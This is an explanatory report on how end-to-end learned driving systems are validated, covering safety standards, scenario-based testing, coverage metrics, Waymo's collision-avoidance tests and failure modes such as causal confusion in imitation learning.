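# How end-to-end learned driving systems are validated when test scenarios cannot cover every situation

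## End-to-end driving systems and why module-by-module checking does not fit them

An end-to-end driving system uses a neural network, trained as a whole, to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. The older design, a modular driving system, divides the work among parts that engineers specify, build and test separately. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the end-to-end idea from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, to PilotNet, which learned to steer from recordings of human drivers. Carmakers in the United States and China now sell cars with end-to-end systems that drive under a driver's supervision.

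Automotive engineers normally argue that a vehicle is safe by showing that each part meets its own requirements and that the parts work together. This is harder with an end-to-end system because its driving software has few internal boundaries where they could set requirements.

Any safety argument, for either design, applies within an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker intends the system to drive. A maker can exclude snow or motorways from the ODD, but not odd events on an ordinary street. Alex Kendall, who runs the British developer Wayve, gave an example in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. His car came across a road worker rolling out something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing, and it had to either pass or yield.

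### One left turn through two designs

In a country that drives on the right, a car making an unprotected left turn has a green light but no green arrow, so it must find a gap in oncoming traffic. In the modular pipeline that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) supply raw data, and each part passes a human-readable result to the next.

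| Part | Output during the turn | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | The car's position and lane on a map | Position error against a reference |
| Perception | "Oncoming car, 70 m away, 14 m/s" | Missed objects, wrong distances and speeds |
| Prediction | Where that car will be over the next few seconds | Forecast against what happened |
| Planning | "Wait", or a path with speeds | Whether the gap was large enough |
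| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Deviation from the planned path |

Suppose the turn takes 4 seconds and the planner's rule adds a 2-second margin, so it needs a gap of 6 seconds. The oncoming car is 70 metres away and travelling at 14 metres per second, so it will arrive in 5 seconds and the planner should wait. If perception wrongly puts the car at 90 metres, the planner calculates 6.4 seconds and makes the turn. Engineers can quickly see from the log that the planner applied its rule correctly and that perception was wrong by 20 metres, so they fix perception and leave the planner unchanged.

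The simplest end-to-end system takes in the same images and outputs a path. If the path cuts across the junction too early, the tester has only the images, the path and the learned weights in between. The network may have misjudged the distance, or it may have learned from impatient human drivers that 5 seconds is enough time to cross. These faults need different repairs but produce the same path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) treats the need to trace a failure to one component as a criterion for choosing between designs, and finds that no architecture is best on every criterion.

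### What the term covers, and who builds what

Few current systems are that simple. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end if training optimises it for the final driving action, whatever its internal structure. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates action-only models, which go straight from sensor data to the driving action, from perception-action models, whose training also includes perception tasks. UniAD, an influential research system, is a perception-action model. Its developers trained detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning together, and a tester can read the intermediate results. Vision-language-action (VLA) models add a language model, and *BLUE* (2026) notes that many of them generate a scene description or a chain of reasoning before the control output. Developers can also add a separate safety layer that checks each path from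 a learned planner before the car follows it. One product may combine several of these features.

Readable outputs are of limited help to a tester. In a jointly trained system, the planning part can use the network's internal signals as well as the object list, so the list may be right while the path depends on something else. Similarly, written reasoning explains a turn only if the text actually determines the path, and Guan and colleagues name the link between language and action as one of the field's open problems.

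Tesla's system comes closest to being a single network. In *Article 39*, its application for European approval, Tesla says a neural network is "at the core" of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and calls the resulting trajectory "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, wrote that in training "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the signals that adjust a network's weights. Tesla also counts automatic emergency braking events that occur while the system is driving, so another function can still apply the brakes. Public sources don't establish how independent that function is from the main network.

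Wayve describes itself in similar terms. Kendall accepted, "at a very simple level", an interviewer's summary of the system as sensor inputs, motion output and a giant neural network in the middle. He added that the architecture must also be functionally safe and support a safety case. He was scornful of hybrids that join a rule-based stack to a learned one, which he thinks often get "the worst of both worlds". There is too little public documentation to classify what Wayve places around the network to meet the safety requirement.

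Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, rejects the end-to-end label. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures". But Waymo's own system is closer to end-to-end than this warning suggests. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end, with readable objects and road layout added alongside the internal signals. This supports the conclusion in the title of Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. By the definition used here, Waymo has an end-to-end system with readable outputs and a safety layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so at least part of the check probably needs assurance of its own, and neither Waymo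 post gives the layer's rules or says how often it overrides the planner.

The Chinese makers XPENG and Li Auto use the name VLA for different systems. XPENG (2026) describes its VLA 2.0 as going directly from vision to action, whereas earlier VLA models first translated the scene into language. Skipping that step makes the system faster but removes the written trace. Monika (2026) reports in *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* that the company announced a wider architecture in November, with separate levels for reasoning, action strategy and real-time control. Neither account specifies which intermediate results an outside tester could read. Li Auto says in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that it has merged its perception, prediction and planning modules into one large model. This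 short description in a financial filing does not specify whether the merged model still produces an object list.

### Why developers want it

Developers give up the readable interfaces between modules because those interfaces also cause problems. Guan and colleagues point out that engineers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with planning. A simple average gives a 20-metre error the same weight for an oncoming car as for a parked car two streets away, though the error matters far more for the oncoming car. Interfaces also discard information. An object list may record a pedestrian's position and speed but omit the raised hand waving the car through. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) observes that errors also accumulate from one module to the next.

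Training the whole system to drive avoids some of this, and it can produce behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed. Kendall described cars that reach a turn with a blocked view, edge forward until they can see, and then complete the turn. He also claims that the approach adapts well to new places and vehicles. Wayve first drove in Tokyo, in a new Nissan vehicle, four months before it gave journalists rides there. That is good evidence of quick adaptation, but it gives little indication of how often such a car would make a dangerous mistake.

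### How carmakers normally show that a system is safe

The main standard, ISO 26262 from the International Organization for Standardization, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic components. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how engineers apply it. They first list vehicle-level hazards, derive a safety goal from each, turn the goals into requirements, and divide the requirements among hardware and software until each unit has its own. Testing then proceeds in the opposite direction, from units to assembled software to the vehicle, which is why engineers draw the process as a V. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation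 arises), and controllability (whether people can still avert the harm), and these ratings yield an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. That level determines how strict the work must be.

For the left turn, a safety goal might be that the car never crosses in front of a vehicle without enough time to clear. To meet this goal, perception must never overstate the distance by more than 5%, and the planner must go only if the computed gap is at least 6 seconds. If both requirements hold and the speed reading is exact, the true gap is at least 6 / 1.05, or about 5.7 seconds. The turn takes 4 seconds, so the car clears with at least 1.7 seconds to spare.

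That conclusion covers every oncoming car at every distance, including those no tester tried. Dividing the system into parts makes this possible, because two limited claims can be checked separately and then combined into a general one.

*Verification* means checking a part or system against its written requirements. *Validation* means checking whether the finished vehicle is safe enough in real use, and so whether the requirements were the right ones. A planner that follows its 6-second rule passes verification even if 6 seconds is too short on wet cobblestones.

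ISO 26262 deals with faults. A car can also cause harm when nothing is broken, for instance when low sun hides a motorcycle from a working camera. ISO 21448, the standard for *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers that case. Its Swedish edition, SIS's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines the aim as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits in performance.

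The standard sorts situations into four areas:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

The motorcycle in low sun belongs to area 2 once someone has recorded it. The developer can then improve the camera or narrow the ODD. Area 3 is harder, and ISO gave it a whole chapter in the draft. Nobody can list the situations in area 3, because a situation leaves the area as soon as somebody describes it. Developers can only search for such situations and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after they have dealt with every known problem.

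### Which steps fail

Engineers can still do the steps at the top of the V for an end-to-end system, such as listing hazards and setting the goal for the left turn. They can also apply ISO 26262 to the brakes, the steering and the computer that runs the network.

An end-to-end system has no separate modules among which engineers can divide the goal. A single network has no perception part to which the 5% limit could apply and no planner to which the 6-second rule could apply, so there are no such requirements to verify inside it. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, is also of little use in unit testing, because a conventional network runs much the same code for an empty road as for a crowded junction. With no module results to combine, testers can only try the whole system on many left turns, and each pass covers only the turn they tried and possibly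 others like it. Retraining adds to the problem because it can change behaviour in any situation, whereas in a modular system engineers can replace one module and retest mainly that module and its connections.

Kendall answers part of this by arguing that developers now have good tools for understanding how such networks reason, and that it is naive to expect to trace each outcome of an intelligent machine to one line of code. He may be right about the tools. They help an engineer find out why the car turned early, but they do not supply the missing requirement, which verification needs.

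Modular systems have a milder form of the same problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) raises the question "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Nobody can write a complete one, so developers train perception on examples. A training set is no substitute, because a specification also covers cases outside the set. As a result, perception is not fully verifiable either, and its testing is in general incomplete, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). The 5% limit in the left turn is therefore only a statistical finding about the distances that testers measured, and the 1.7 seconds are only as reliable as that finding. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already concluded that for perception the demand for a complete specification "must be relaxed".

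A modular design confines the unspecified behavior to a part with a readable output, so engineers can measure its errors and catch some of them with simple rules. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests discarding any "pedestrian" taller than 9 feet. This advantage shrinks as developers replace hand-written prediction and planning with learned versions. In an end-to-end system, the unspecified part extends from the sensors to the planned path.

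Written requirements for the training data can replace some of the lost specification. The 2017 analysis recommended writing them carefully, and the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) announces a method, developed with Wayve, for testing datasets based on the ODD. Such checks can show that the network trained on left turns in rain, but not what it learned from them. Safety assurance therefore depends less on verifying parts and more on validating the whole vehicle.

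### Supervised and driverless use

The evidence needed to validate a driving system depends on who is responsible for catching its mistakes. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human constantly supervises. At level 3, the system does the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, but a human must take over on request. At level 4, the system needs no human fallback within its ODD and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong.

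A system's SAE level describes what it is designed to do, not how well it drives. Tesla, which sells its system as level 2, quotes SAE's statement that the level "expresses the design intention for the feature". The same network could in principle be used at level 2 or level 4, but its maker would have to prove different things. At level 2, if the car starts its left turn too early and the driver brakes, the driver and system together have worked. The maker must therefore show that drivers stay attentive and can step in soon enough. Tesla likewise attributes its collision figures to the network together with driver monitoring, warnings, driver education and the driver's ability to take over.

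At level 4, no driver is expected to brake, so the controllability rating in ISO 26262 can no longer assume that one will step in. The manufacturer must show that the system, without a driver's help, makes such errors rarely enough and handles its own failures. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites a newer document, ISO/TS 5083, that extends the principles of ISO 26262 to vehicles without a driver as fallback.

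Waymo argues that improving a level 2 system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", because human supervisors smooth over situations without noticing. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since several rivals are taking that route. In March 2026, XPENG still described VLA 2.0 as a supervised system while road-testing a robotaxi that used it. By November, XPENG was carrying passengers in level 4 trials with nobody in the driver's seat. Shirouzu reports in *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans* that Wayve, which supplies carmakers, plans to put its system into Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network. Waymo's point still holds, because whenever a supervisor brakes, the record no longer shows what the system would have done next. A developer who wants to use supervised miles as evidence for driverless operation has to reconstruct it.

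## Scenario-based testing and how coverage is measured

Dangerous situations are too rare on the road to wait for, so developers construct them to validate a vehicle. In scenario-based testing, engineers describe how a traffic situation unfolds, run the vehicle or its software through it in simulation, on a test track or on the road, and check the result against a pass criterion. This suits an end-to-end driving system in one respect, because the tester can judge how the car drives without knowing why it drives that way.

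A cut-in on a motorway is a common example. A slower car in the next lane moves in front of the test car, which has to brake or steer to avoid it.

### Where the scenarios come from

PEGASUS (2019), a German research project on motorway automation, developed much of the method for scenario-based testing. It drew on data from test drives, driving simulators, field studies and accident records, and on laws, standards and guidelines.

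These sources have different gaps. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that crash databases lack detail about how vehicles moved before impact and underreport some types of collision. Driving logs record those movements but contain few serious conflicts. Experts can add situations that nobody has recorded. Waymo's engineers did this by combining types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls, then removing combinations that could not produce a conflict or that lay outside the ODD.

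The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association objects to scenario catalogues that rely mainly on recorded data. Its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) argues that even after recordings are sorted into categories, coverage still depends on how much driving was recorded. Shared recordings may also contain only images and vehicle paths, which don't show what the car's own sensors misread.

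The association (JAMA) starts from physics instead. Traffic situations are unlimited, but only a few physical principles govern them. Light and radio waves determine what the sensors receive, the geometry of motion determines whether two vehicles collide, and the forces on the tyres determine whether the car can follow its path. For the cut-in, this approach yields tests with low sun behind the other car, different speeds and gaps, and a slippery road. Engineers then use traffic and accident data to look for anything the analysis missed. JAMA says this structure can cover all the safety-relevant root causes.

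That claim is hard to accept for an end-to-end system. We can predict from physics that glare will wash out part of an image, but not that a network trained mostly on cars cutting in from the left will react late to one cutting in from the right.

The international standard ISO 34502, published in November 2022 (ISO, 2022), has the same limitation, which ISO acknowledges in the text. Its analysis starts from traffic and considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, leaving the limits of machine learning algorithms to a separate analysis of the system. A regulator can therefore apply one catalogue of scenarios to many different systems, but the catalogue includes scenarios because traffic makes them risky, never because a particular network handles them badly.

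ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways, and PEGASUS worked on a narrower case. Hungar (2018), in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing*, lists its conditions as speeds up to 130 km/h and ordinary weather, and excludes entering and leaving the motorway. City streets, where several end-to-end systems now drive, have far more kinds of road user and manoeuvre.

### From a general type to one test

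Engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail, a scheme that Kusano and colleagues credit to PEGASUS. The numbers below are illustrative, except the upper limit on sideways speed, which JAMA took from observed traffic.

| Level | What it contains | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A slower car from the next lane moves in front of the test car |
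| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Test car 20–36 m/s; other car 5–15 m/s slower; gap 10–50 m; sideways speed 0.5–1.8 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for every parameter | Test car 30 m/s; other car 20 m/s; gap 25 m; sideways speed 1.2 m/s |

Only a concrete scenario can be run. The logical level involves most of the judgement, because whoever sets the ranges decides which cut-ins the tests can include. A range that stops at a lateral speed of 1.8 m/s leaves out a driver who swerves across at 3 m/s.

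JAMA bases its limits on a principle from a 2019 United Nations document, which says automated vehicles must not cause injury crashes that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". JAMA uses foreseeability to set the parameter ranges and preventability to set the pass limit. It accepts no crashes that are both foreseeable and preventable. If a crash is foreseeable but no careful driver could prevent it, the system should reduce the harm. Crashes that nobody foresaw but that a driver could have prevented are used to improve later systems. Crashes that were neither foreseeable nor preventable are left to insurance, medical care and the law.

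The worrying crash for an end-to-end system is one that an attentive driver would have avoided but that no test in the catalogue would have exposed.

### What counts as a pass

JAMA models a "competent and careful human driver" to decide which cut-ins are preventable. The model driver recognises a cut-in when the other car drifts further sideways than cars normally wander within a lane. The driver perceives danger after another 0.72 metres of sideways movement, if a collision is no more than 2 seconds away at the current closing speed. Braking starts 0.75 seconds later and takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

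In the concrete scenario above, the test car is closing at 10 m/s. If the gap is 25 metres when the model driver recognises the cut-in, it is 19 metres when the driver perceives danger, because the other car takes 0.6 seconds to move 0.72 metres sideways at 1.2 m/s. The gap then shrinks by about 17 metres: 7.5 before braking starts, 5.5 while the braking force builds, and 3.9 under full braking until the speeds match. The model driver avoids the crash by 2 metres, so the automated car must avoid it too. With an initial gap of 20 metres, only 14 would remain when the driver perceived danger. The model driver would crash, so JAMA's limit would not require the automated car to avoid the collision.

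The limit depends heavily on small choices. The 0.72 metres is the highest sideways speed observed in traffic, 1.8 m/s, multiplied by 0.4 seconds. That time comes from a simulator test with 20 ordinary drivers, who took about 0.8 seconds to perceive danger at their first cut-in and 0.4 at their second, when they were wary. JAMA used the second figure. If it had used 0.8 seconds, the model driver in the 25-metre case would have perceived danger with 13 metres left and crashed, and the test would have been classed as "unpreventable" instead of "preventable".

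The two kinds of test objective in ISO 34502 are a reference driver and a limit on how often something may happen, for example no critical behaviour during a set number of test hours. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) combines fixed rules for some criteria with statistical measures for others. The criteria are meant to tolerate small departures from driving norms in critical situations. For example, a car that briefly crosses a lane marking to avoid a cut-in should not fail for that alone.

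### Too many combinations

Describing a cut-in takes more than four parameters. A fuller list might include the two speeds, the gap, the sideways speed, how hard the other car brakes afterwards, lane width, curvature, slope, road grip, sun height, rain, the type and colour of the other vehicle, and the distances to cars behind and alongside. If testers try 5 values for each of these 15 parameters, they get 5¹⁵, or about 30.5 billion, concrete scenarios. Running them all one after another, at one second each, would take about 970 years.

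A thousand computers running in parallel would finish in about a year, but four more parameters would bring the time back up to about 600 years. These estimates are for only one functional scenario, and five values per parameter is still a coarse grid.

*Pairwise testing* reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values for any two parameters occur together in at least one test. Fifteen parameters form 105 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the tests must include 2,625 combinations. Each test includes 105 of them, one for each pair of parameters, so known constructions need fewer than 50 tests to include them all.

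Pairwise testing assumes that every failure depends on at most two values. Suppose a network misses the other car only when the sun is low, the car is silver and the gap is short. A pairwise set is sure to test each pair of these conditions, but it may never test all three together. In this example, 50 tests can include at most 40% of the possible three-value combinations. Testers can require every three-value combination instead, but this takes more tests. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026), coverage arguments usually consider factors one at a time or in combinations of up to two or three.

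Pairwise testing also assumes that engineers listed the right parameters and that the five values represent the rest of the range. These assumptions are reasonable for conventional software that compares a speed with a threshold. A network that processes whole images has no short list of inputs, and its behaviour may depend on a pattern on the side of a lorry that no engineer thought to vary.

Waymo used a different method, which Kusano and colleagues call segmentation. Engineers pick representative cases and drop parameters that they expect not to matter. For example, when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, the road having two lanes or five in that direction makes little difference. They do vary whether a parked van hides the driveway, because that matters. Testing every possible appearance of every object would have made the test set hundreds to thousands of times larger.

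Waymo could leave out most of those variations partly because separate tests of its perception subsystem gave its engineers confidence that the car would respond the same way to different versions of the same object. Without such results, the developer of a single-network system needs either many more whole-vehicle tests or some other reason to treat a red hatchback and a silver one as equivalent.

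Once engineers have a list of scenarios, they have to turn it into tests and decide which to run first. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) covers this step. It distinguishes a scenario from a test case, which adds the test platform, the steps and the expected result. Testers can evaluate test cases by criteria such as how frequent, critical and complex the scenario is. After a run, they compare what they specified with what happened, since a planned 25-metre cut-in may become a 31-metre one if the test car slowed early. They also check whether the simulation was valid. The standard gives recommendations, but no requirements, for measuring coverage after the tests. According to ISO's summary, it applies to systems at SAE level 3 and above, so the supervised end-to-end systems now on sale fall outside its stated scope.

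### What a coverage percentage measures

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests or recordings include. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) builds on an earlier argument that a useful measure must give a percentage and that 100% must be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven do not meet these requirements because they have no upper limit, and the number of faults found does not because nobody knows the total. Reaching 100% requires a finite list of situations, which someone has to write.

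The three researchers tried four measures on highD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the test car and automatically extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, including 2,992 cut-ins. They also used 18 tags to describe details such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside in the left lane".

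| Measure | What it counts | Result on highD |
|---|---|---|
| Tag-based | Combinations of tag and category with enough recorded scenarios | 100% when 10 scenarios per combination are enough |
| Time-based | Moments that belong to at least one scenario | About 75% |
| Actor-based | Nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario | 100% only for vehicles in the same lane, up to 10 m ahead |
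| Actor-over-time | Share of the time near the test car during which each vehicle is in a scenario | Nearly the same for vehicles ahead in the lane, generally a little lower elsewhere |

The tag-based measure works as follows. Ten categories and 18 tags make 180 combinations. If *N* is the number of recorded scenarios in a combination and *n* is the number required, then:

coverage = sum of min(*n*, *N*) over all combinations ÷ (*n* × number of combinations)

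The recordings contain 161 cut-ins with a vehicle alongside in the left lane, where it could block an evasive swerve. The rarest of the 180 combinations has 12 recordings. Coverage is therefore 100% when *n*, the number of recordings required per combination, is 10. With *n* = 100, the rarest combination has only 12 of the 100 required, so coverage falls below 100%.

The 100% figure means that each of 18 chosen details occurred at least 10 times with each of 10 chosen categories. The study tested no driving systems, so the figure does not show that any system passed a test. It also does not cover motorcycles or snow, which had no tags.

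The time-based result depends heavily on which categories are listed. In the uncovered quarter of the recordings, no other vehicle was doing anything that matched the 10 categories. The researchers found that adding one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the test car), would raise the figure from 75% to 100% without any new recordings. They also point out that using only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would give 100% while describing almost nothing. A detector that falsely reports cut-ins also raises the figure.

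Engineers can still use low values to find the vehicles or moments their categories ignore. In highD, for example, vehicles two lanes away never played a main part in any scenario. A high value supports the claim that testing is sufficient only as far as the list of categories is justified. De Gelder and colleagues leave open what value would be high enough. They also distinguish coverage from *completeness*, meaning whether the data and the scenarios contain all the relevant details.

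### Graph-based and learned measures

Two newer approaches are meant to depend less on separate rules for each scenario type. Mühlenstädt and Bause turn each traffic scene into a graph whose points represent road users and whose links show who is ahead of, beside or facing whom. They drew 18 small patterns by hand, including a cut-in, and used a program to search for them in larger scenes. They compared 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities, with 2,050 scenes they generated in the CARLA simulator.

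The patterns covered 62% of the points in the graphs, but the comparison between the two datasets is more informative. A cut-out at an intersection, where the car ahead changes lanes and may expose an obstacle, occurred in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones, so tests using only those simulated scenes would rarely have included it.

The same researchers also trained a network to place similar scenes close together in an abstract space, without using the list of hand-drawn patterns. Testers could then look for regions that contain many real scenes but no simulated ones. This method still requires deciding what makes scenes similar. The network received the types, speeds and relative positions of road users, but no images. It would therefore place two cut-ins with the same geometry close together even if one happened in blinding sun, although the glare could decide the outcome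 for a system that drives from camera images.

In *SCOUT* (2025), Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro automate the labelling instead. They used 90,000 short scenes from Nuro's vehicles and a list of 68 conflict types from a large American study of human driving. A mostly automated tool labelled 10,000 scenes, which they used to train and test a vision-language model. That model labelled the other 80,000, and a much smaller network, also called SCOUT, learned to reproduce its labels from signals the vehicle's perception software had already computed.

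SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the larger model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Its average F1 score, which reflects both missed conflicts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, is 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. This is accurate enough to show roughly which conflicts a fleet has rarely encountered. SCOUT is less suitable for certifying that the data contains a rare conflict, because it misses about a fifth of conflicts on average across categories and some of its detections are wrong.

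Because SCOUT relies on the vehicle's own signals, its coverage report could miss the same situations that the driving system misses. If the perception software barely detects a motorcycle, for example, SCOUT may not count the conflict with it.

### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Waymo's 2022 account is still one of the most detailed public descriptions of scenario testing for driverless cars in cities. The software Waymo tested had separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so the results are not evidence about the newer end-to-end model. The tests covered conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo assessed sensor failures by other means.

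For its launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo began with the scenarios from its earlier service in the Phoenix suburbs and looked for ways the new areas differed. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians within a 10-second window were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, so engineers staged scenes in which a person breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. They also added scooter riders who suddenly leave a crossing and a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. The final set had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Waymo ran all of them in simulation, many from sensor data recorded on its test tracks.

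Waymo compared the automated car with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Waymo acknowledges that no human drives with such constant attention. The model's response time depends on how quickly the surprising event develops, and Waymo set it to react faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles. To pass, the automated car had to have no more collisions than NIEON within each group, and no more events with a substantial risk of serious injury.

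Kusano and colleagues report that the system met the criterion on both counts, but they do not publish the collision numbers. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. Waymo's system removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, and the reference driver, NIEON, removed 84%. Both studies come from Waymo, which also built the reference driver and the simulator, and 16 conflicts is a small sample.

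NIEON is a demanding standard for reacting to danger, but a weaker check on whether the car should have been in danger at all, because it copies the automated car's behaviour until the conflict starts. If the car approaches a crowd too fast, NIEON starts from the same speed. The criterion applies to groups of scenarios, so the car can pass despite crashing in a scenario that NIEON avoids, if it does better in others. JAMA's limit is stricter on this point because it allows no preventable crash within the foreseeable range.

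One software release met the relative criterion even though it had more simulated collisions than the previous version in scenarios with crossing pedestrians. The new version braked earlier and harder for pedestrians, whereas the old one had passed close by them. The earlier braking also changed the situation NIEON started from, which made NIEON's results worse too. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and did no further testing. That may have been the right decision, but it was based on engineers' review of individual cases rather than the score.

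Before the driverless launch, Waymo also checked its catalogue against 419 simulated collisions, each based on a moment when a safety driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The catalogue covered most of these events, as Kusano and colleagues emphasise, but had no matching scenario for 106 of them, or 25%. Nearly half of the missing cases involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways. These gaps remained even though Waymo had built the catalogue from crash databases, naturalistic driving studies, years of its own logs and a systematic analysis of combinations. The engineers added scenarios for the missing events, but this did not show how many of the next 419 events would also be missing from the catalogue.

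## Why full coverage cannot be shown, and how to estimate what is missing

There are three gaps between what testers have tried and what a car will meet. Some scenario types are missing from the tests, such as those in the 106 simulated collisions that had no match in Waymo's catalogue. Testers also leave most parameter values within each known type untested, and both the world and the software change after the tests end.

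Nobody can prove that any of these gaps is closed. To show that no scenario type is missing, a developer would have to compare the catalogue with a full list of what can happen on roads, and no such list exists. Within a known type such as the cut-in, passing tests on some concrete versions proves that the system can handle the type only if there is reason to expect the same result on the rest.

Tests can only sample past conditions, so their results may not hold after later changes. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. A developer can rerun the whole scenario catalogue on each new release, but cannot test how that release will handle next year's traffic.

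### Why one pass says little about nearby cases

Testers of conventional software divide the inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups within which the software should behave alike, so that one test can stand for the whole group. A modular planner that needs a 6-second gap treats 7 and 9 seconds identically, so testers can concentrate on values close to 6. An end-to-end network has no such hand-written threshold, so testers don't know where its classes begin and end.

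A weaker assumption is that a car that copes with a hard case always copes with easier ones. If this holds, testers need to run only the hardest cases, which would still save a great deal of testing. Li, Sifakis and colleagues built a test method on this assumption in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), they checked the assumption on eight openly available autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end.

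The test car had to merge, change lanes or cross an intersection in front of an approaching car, with a stationary car on the road beyond. For each starting position and speed, the researchers varied the distances to the other two cars. Increasing either distance makes the task easier, because every manoeuvre that is safe at the shorter distance is still safe at the longer one.

All four end-to-end systems handled some hard cases safely but failed easier ones, in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases in the scenario types where this occurred. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did this, in 3.9% of lane-change cases. These are research systems, so the percentages do not carry over to commercial cars. The modular systems were not safe overall either. At intersections with yield signs, Autoware misjudged the narrowest usable gaps in 61.2% of cases, and the end-to-end Transfuser did so in 71.5%. Testers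 can calculate the limit near which these gap failures occur, but failures in easy cases can occur anywhere.

Adding one car can also reverse a decision. When a single car was approaching 35 metres from the merge point, the end-to-end system LMDrive merged ahead of it. When a second car followed at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the gap in front of the first car was unchanged. Waiting was safe, but the extra car should not have affected the decision. Much smaller changes can alter an image network's output. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows a known example in which a classifier no longer recognises a bus after a change so slight that it has to be magnified on the slide.

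Li and colleagues found that a state the car has already driven through safely may be unsafe as a starting point. In one test, the modular Carla autopilot started at 5 m/s and crossed ahead of an approaching car. The researchers then started a new test from a point on that run 2.7 metres past the original start, with Carla moving at 6.3 m/s and the approaching car where it had been at that moment. This time Carla accelerated less and collided. None of the eight autopilots accelerated consistently between such tests, so the problem is not limited to end-to-end systems. In a modular system, however, engineers can look for the cause in the part that sets the speed.

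### Learning from a misleading cue

Many end-to-end systems learn at least partly by imitating recorded human driving. The recordings contain the drivers' actions but not their reasons, so if two things nearly always occur together, the network may learn to depend on the wrong one. This error is known as *causal confusion*.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, demonstrated this in standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. They found that giving the learner more information could make it perform worse. Extra information can include cues that predict the expert's action without having caused it.

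A car's own speed is one such cue. In recordings, a stationary car is usually still stationary a fraction of a second later. A network can therefore predict most of the driver's actions at a red light by copying the current speed, and then fail to start moving when the light turns green. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls this the "inertia problem" and proposes a causal learning method to address it.

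Testing the network on recordings set aside for that purpose may not reveal the error, because the misleading cue predicts the right action there too. Testers have to separate the cue from the real cause, for example by turning the light green while the car is still stationary. They can do this deliberately only for cues they already suspect.

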